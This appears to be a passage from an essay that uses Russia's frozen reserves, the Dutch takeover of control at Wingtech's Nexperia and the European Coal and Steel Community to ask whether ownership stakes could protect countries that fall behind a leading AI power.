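Russia's central bank had about $640 billion of reserves when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of them. The frozen assets were foreign bonds and deposits, which carried no votes. Most were held at Euroclear, a Brussels company that keeps securities and records who owns them, so Russia's access to them depended on Belgian and European Union law. Russia could still use its gold, which was in its own vaults, and its Chinese currency.

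The reserves did not deter the invasion, possibly in part because the freeze was unexpected. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the following month that nobody had predicted it. A host state that wants foreign assets to deter an attack has to threaten to freeze them, but the threat would also discourage foreigners from investing.

Russia had recovered nothing by late 2026, but European governments had not confiscated the principal. Euroclear held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). Earnings on these assets support an earlier loan to Ukraine, as Zoria explains in *Belgium points Ukraine to next year's European loan* (2026).

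The European Commission wanted to go further and use the cash itself. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda* (2026) reports that Belgium persuaded the other members in December 2025 to borrow €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine instead. Belgium feared that Russia could win large compensation if Europe used the money. In August 2026 Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked to reopen the question, according to Meduza's *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate* (2026). The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026) reports that the Commission then resumed work on several options, including moving the assets into a separate entity. But in November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that including the assets in talks on the next long-term budget would make those talks impossible.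 The Commission proposed another loan, of €45 billion, the same day, according to Shandra's *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table* (2026).

Russia has meanwhile gone to court. A Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and Euroclear sued in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). In September, Russia's central bank challenged the EU regulation that prevents it from recovering the money, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

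Fear of such claims has probably helped protect the principal, particularly because so much of the risk falls on one small country. But Russia has still been unable to use the money during the war.

### The Chinese owner of a Dutch chip maker

The Chinese company Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, which is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and makes simple, cheap chips, many of them for cars. Wingtech bought the company between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

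Physical control of Nexperia's production was divided. The company made silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then sent most to China for cutting, packaging and testing. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that the plant in Dongguan, China, accounted for about 70% of shipments. The parent company was subject to Dutch law.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used its 1952 Goods Availability Act for the first time. The order let the economy minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business, according to the government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who was also Wingtech's controlling shareholder, of improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign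 entity. In a separate case brought by board members, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang in October and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

In *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal denies that it expropriated anyone, because the shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary, which has only temporarily lost its majority of the votes. The one share it still controls lets the subsidiary attend shareholder meetings and see shareholder information. The court therefore separated voting rights from ownership in a company with a single owner and no special share classes. Bostrom's scheme would limit any one country to about 20% of an AI company, but this case suggests that even 100% would not guarantee control if the host state's government or courts objected.

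China retaliated in October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia supplied 49% of the electronic components used in the European car industry, according to a German newspaper's estimate cited in *China to exempt Nexperia chips from semiconductor export ban* (Crellin, 2025). The components were technically replaceable, but finding other suppliers would take time. On 29 October, European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production within days (Transport Topics, 2025).

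China began granting exemptions from its export ban after President Trump met President Xi. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. In the government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister called the suspension a constructive response to China's "show of goodwill". The export ban was probably an important reason for the suspension, although the US-China trade deal was being negotiated at the same time and also covered Nexperia.

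But Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. The court left its measures in force, then upheld them in February 2026 and ordered an investigation. Nexperia's Chinese plants could no longer get the company's European wafers, and its Dutch headquarters could no longer use those plants. The Chinese side found local wafer suppliers and expected to have a complete domestic supply chain for its main products by the end of 2026. The Dutch side added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Each side's investment reduces the harm the other can do by refusing to cooperate.

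Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of control, and in August 2026 the court there froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia sued Wingtech, its parent, for damages it estimates at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million.

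The court-appointed officials are now looking for outside investors. According to Wingtech, they prefer a plan that would leave it with the Chinese companies and only a minority of the rest. The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech or currently plan to divide the company. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China.

Wingtech's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 93% lower than a year earlier. Part of the fall may be due to accounting, since a parent normally stops counting the sales of a subsidiary it no longer controls. But Wingtech's shares also fell by more than 70% in 2026, so investors evidently thought the loss was real.

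### Coal and steel after 1945

In 1950 France feared that West German industry would outgrow its own. The Western Allies limited West German steel production to 11.1 million tonnes a year, but West Germany wanted to produce 14 million. Jean Monnet, who ran French economic planning, warned his government that France would refuse, the Americans would insist, and France would give way. German industry would then pull ahead, as it had before both world wars.

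Monnet proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common authority. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, announced the plan on 9 May 1950, and said it would make war between the two countries "materially impossible", because armies depended on both industries. In April 1951, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan for atomic energy four years earlier, but West Germany was in a much weaker position to refuse. It was still under occupation, and the Community would replace the body through which the Allies controlled the Ruhr's coal and steel.

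The Community did not own any mines or steelworks, and the treaty left existing ownership alone. What the members gave up was the freedom to run these industries as they liked. They could no longer impose tariffs or quotas on coal and steel from one another, or subsidise their own producers. A High Authority of nine people, who could not take instructions from any government, enforced the rules. It could

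- tax producers, up to 1% of the value of their output without special permission
- demand information from companies, including their investment plans, and check it
- forbid cartels and block mergers
- fine companies that broke the rules, subject to appeal to a new court.

No single member could command the High Authority. Each could learn a good deal about what the others were building, which would have made it harder to return secretly to large-scale arms production. This arrangement addressed France's fear much more directly than a dividend from German steel companies would have.

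In practice the authority was weaker than the treaty suggests. When Europe had too much coal in 1959, the authority asked the governments for power to set production quotas, and the largest members refused. In *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe* (1991), John Gillingham finds that the Community achieved few of its economic aims, but he credits the negotiations with ending the long struggle over the Ruhr. Alan Milward gives the Community more weight in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984). He sees it as close to the peace settlement that France and Germany had never signed, and as a bargain between national interests more than a triumph of European idealism.

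Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) instead attributes stability to the American military presence in Europe and the limits on German military power. The debate over German rearmament supports him, since supervising the steel industry was evidently not enough to reassure France. France proposed a common European army, but its parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954, two years after the High Authority started work. Soon afterwards France accepted a German army, but only inside NATO, with British and American troops on the continent and a German promise not to make nuclear weapons.

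In the 1950s, both countries also feared the Soviet Union far more than they feared each other. Because all these conditions arrived within a few years, historians cannot measure the Community's separate effect. It probably deserves much of the credit for ending the quarrel over coal and steel, and less for the peace.

The American role is the hardest part to reproduce for AI. The United States was stronger than France and West Germany and could protect each from the other. If the United States leads in AI, no stronger country can protect the followers from it.

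### When owners were paid

An owner can recover its money and still lose by waiting. The last column of the table shows how much a leader growing 30% a year, as in the earlier example, would have grown while the owner waited.

| Owner | Time without a final settlement | What it did not get back | How much such a leader would grow meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | About 12 years, from 1979 | The right to enriched uranium | 23-fold |
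| Suez Canal shareholders | 2 years, from 1956 | The canal | 1.7-fold |
| Russia | Almost 5 years so far | Use of the frozen reserves | 3.5-fold |
| Wingtech | Over a year so far | Control of Nexperia | 1.4-fold |

Iran and the canal company got most of their money because France and Egypt eventually had more to gain from normal relations than from continuing the dispute. Both settled their claims through negotiation, which is also how OpenAI's profit cap ended. Neither recovered what had made its investment strategically valuable. During the confrontations, the governments in control withheld money as well as influence. France stopped Iran's dividends under the UN sanctions of 2006, and Europe diverted the earnings on Russia's reserves.

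Legal protection worked slowly, but it has so far kept Russia's principal intact and left Wingtech the legal owner of its shares. That might be acceptable to a follower that feared only for its pension fund, but one that feared conquest would need the money or the votes during the crisis, and none of these owners had both.

Counter-threats helped most when the owner's side controlled something the other side needed immediately. China's ban on chip exports threatened car factories within weeks, even though the chips were cheap and simple. Russia's lawsuits made Belgium cautious but did not free its frozen money. Britain used its army to take control of the Suez Canal in 1882, but this failed in 1956 because the United States could do more damage to the British economy than Britain could withstand.

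Even a successful counter-threat can weaken over time. China's hold over Nexperia's supply is weakening as the Dutch side builds capacity elsewhere. Egypt waited for British troops to leave before it nationalised the Suez Canal, which fits the commitment problem, though Nasser also had more immediate reasons to act.

These cases are a poor guide to how often foreign investors lose out, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Norway's state fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and collects dividends every year with little trouble. Most passive investors never face a confrontation with the host state, and a follower on good terms with the leader might do as well as Norway. Some of the owners were also partly to blame. Iran had cancelled its own contract, Russia had invaded a neighbour, and the Dutch court found reasons to doubt how Nexperia's chief executive had run the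 company. A better-behaved owner might keep its rights, but the host state would have a large say in what counted as good behaviour.

None of the partners grew nearly as fast as the rates imagined for AI. West Germany's economy grew by roughly 8% a year in the 1950s and France's by roughly 5%, so Germany's output grew by about a third relative to France's over the decade. In the earlier example, the leader starts level with the follower and produces ten times as much after the same period. Monnet's institutions had years to win trust while the two countries were still similar in strength. Followers of a fast-growing AI power would have much less time to build similar institutions.
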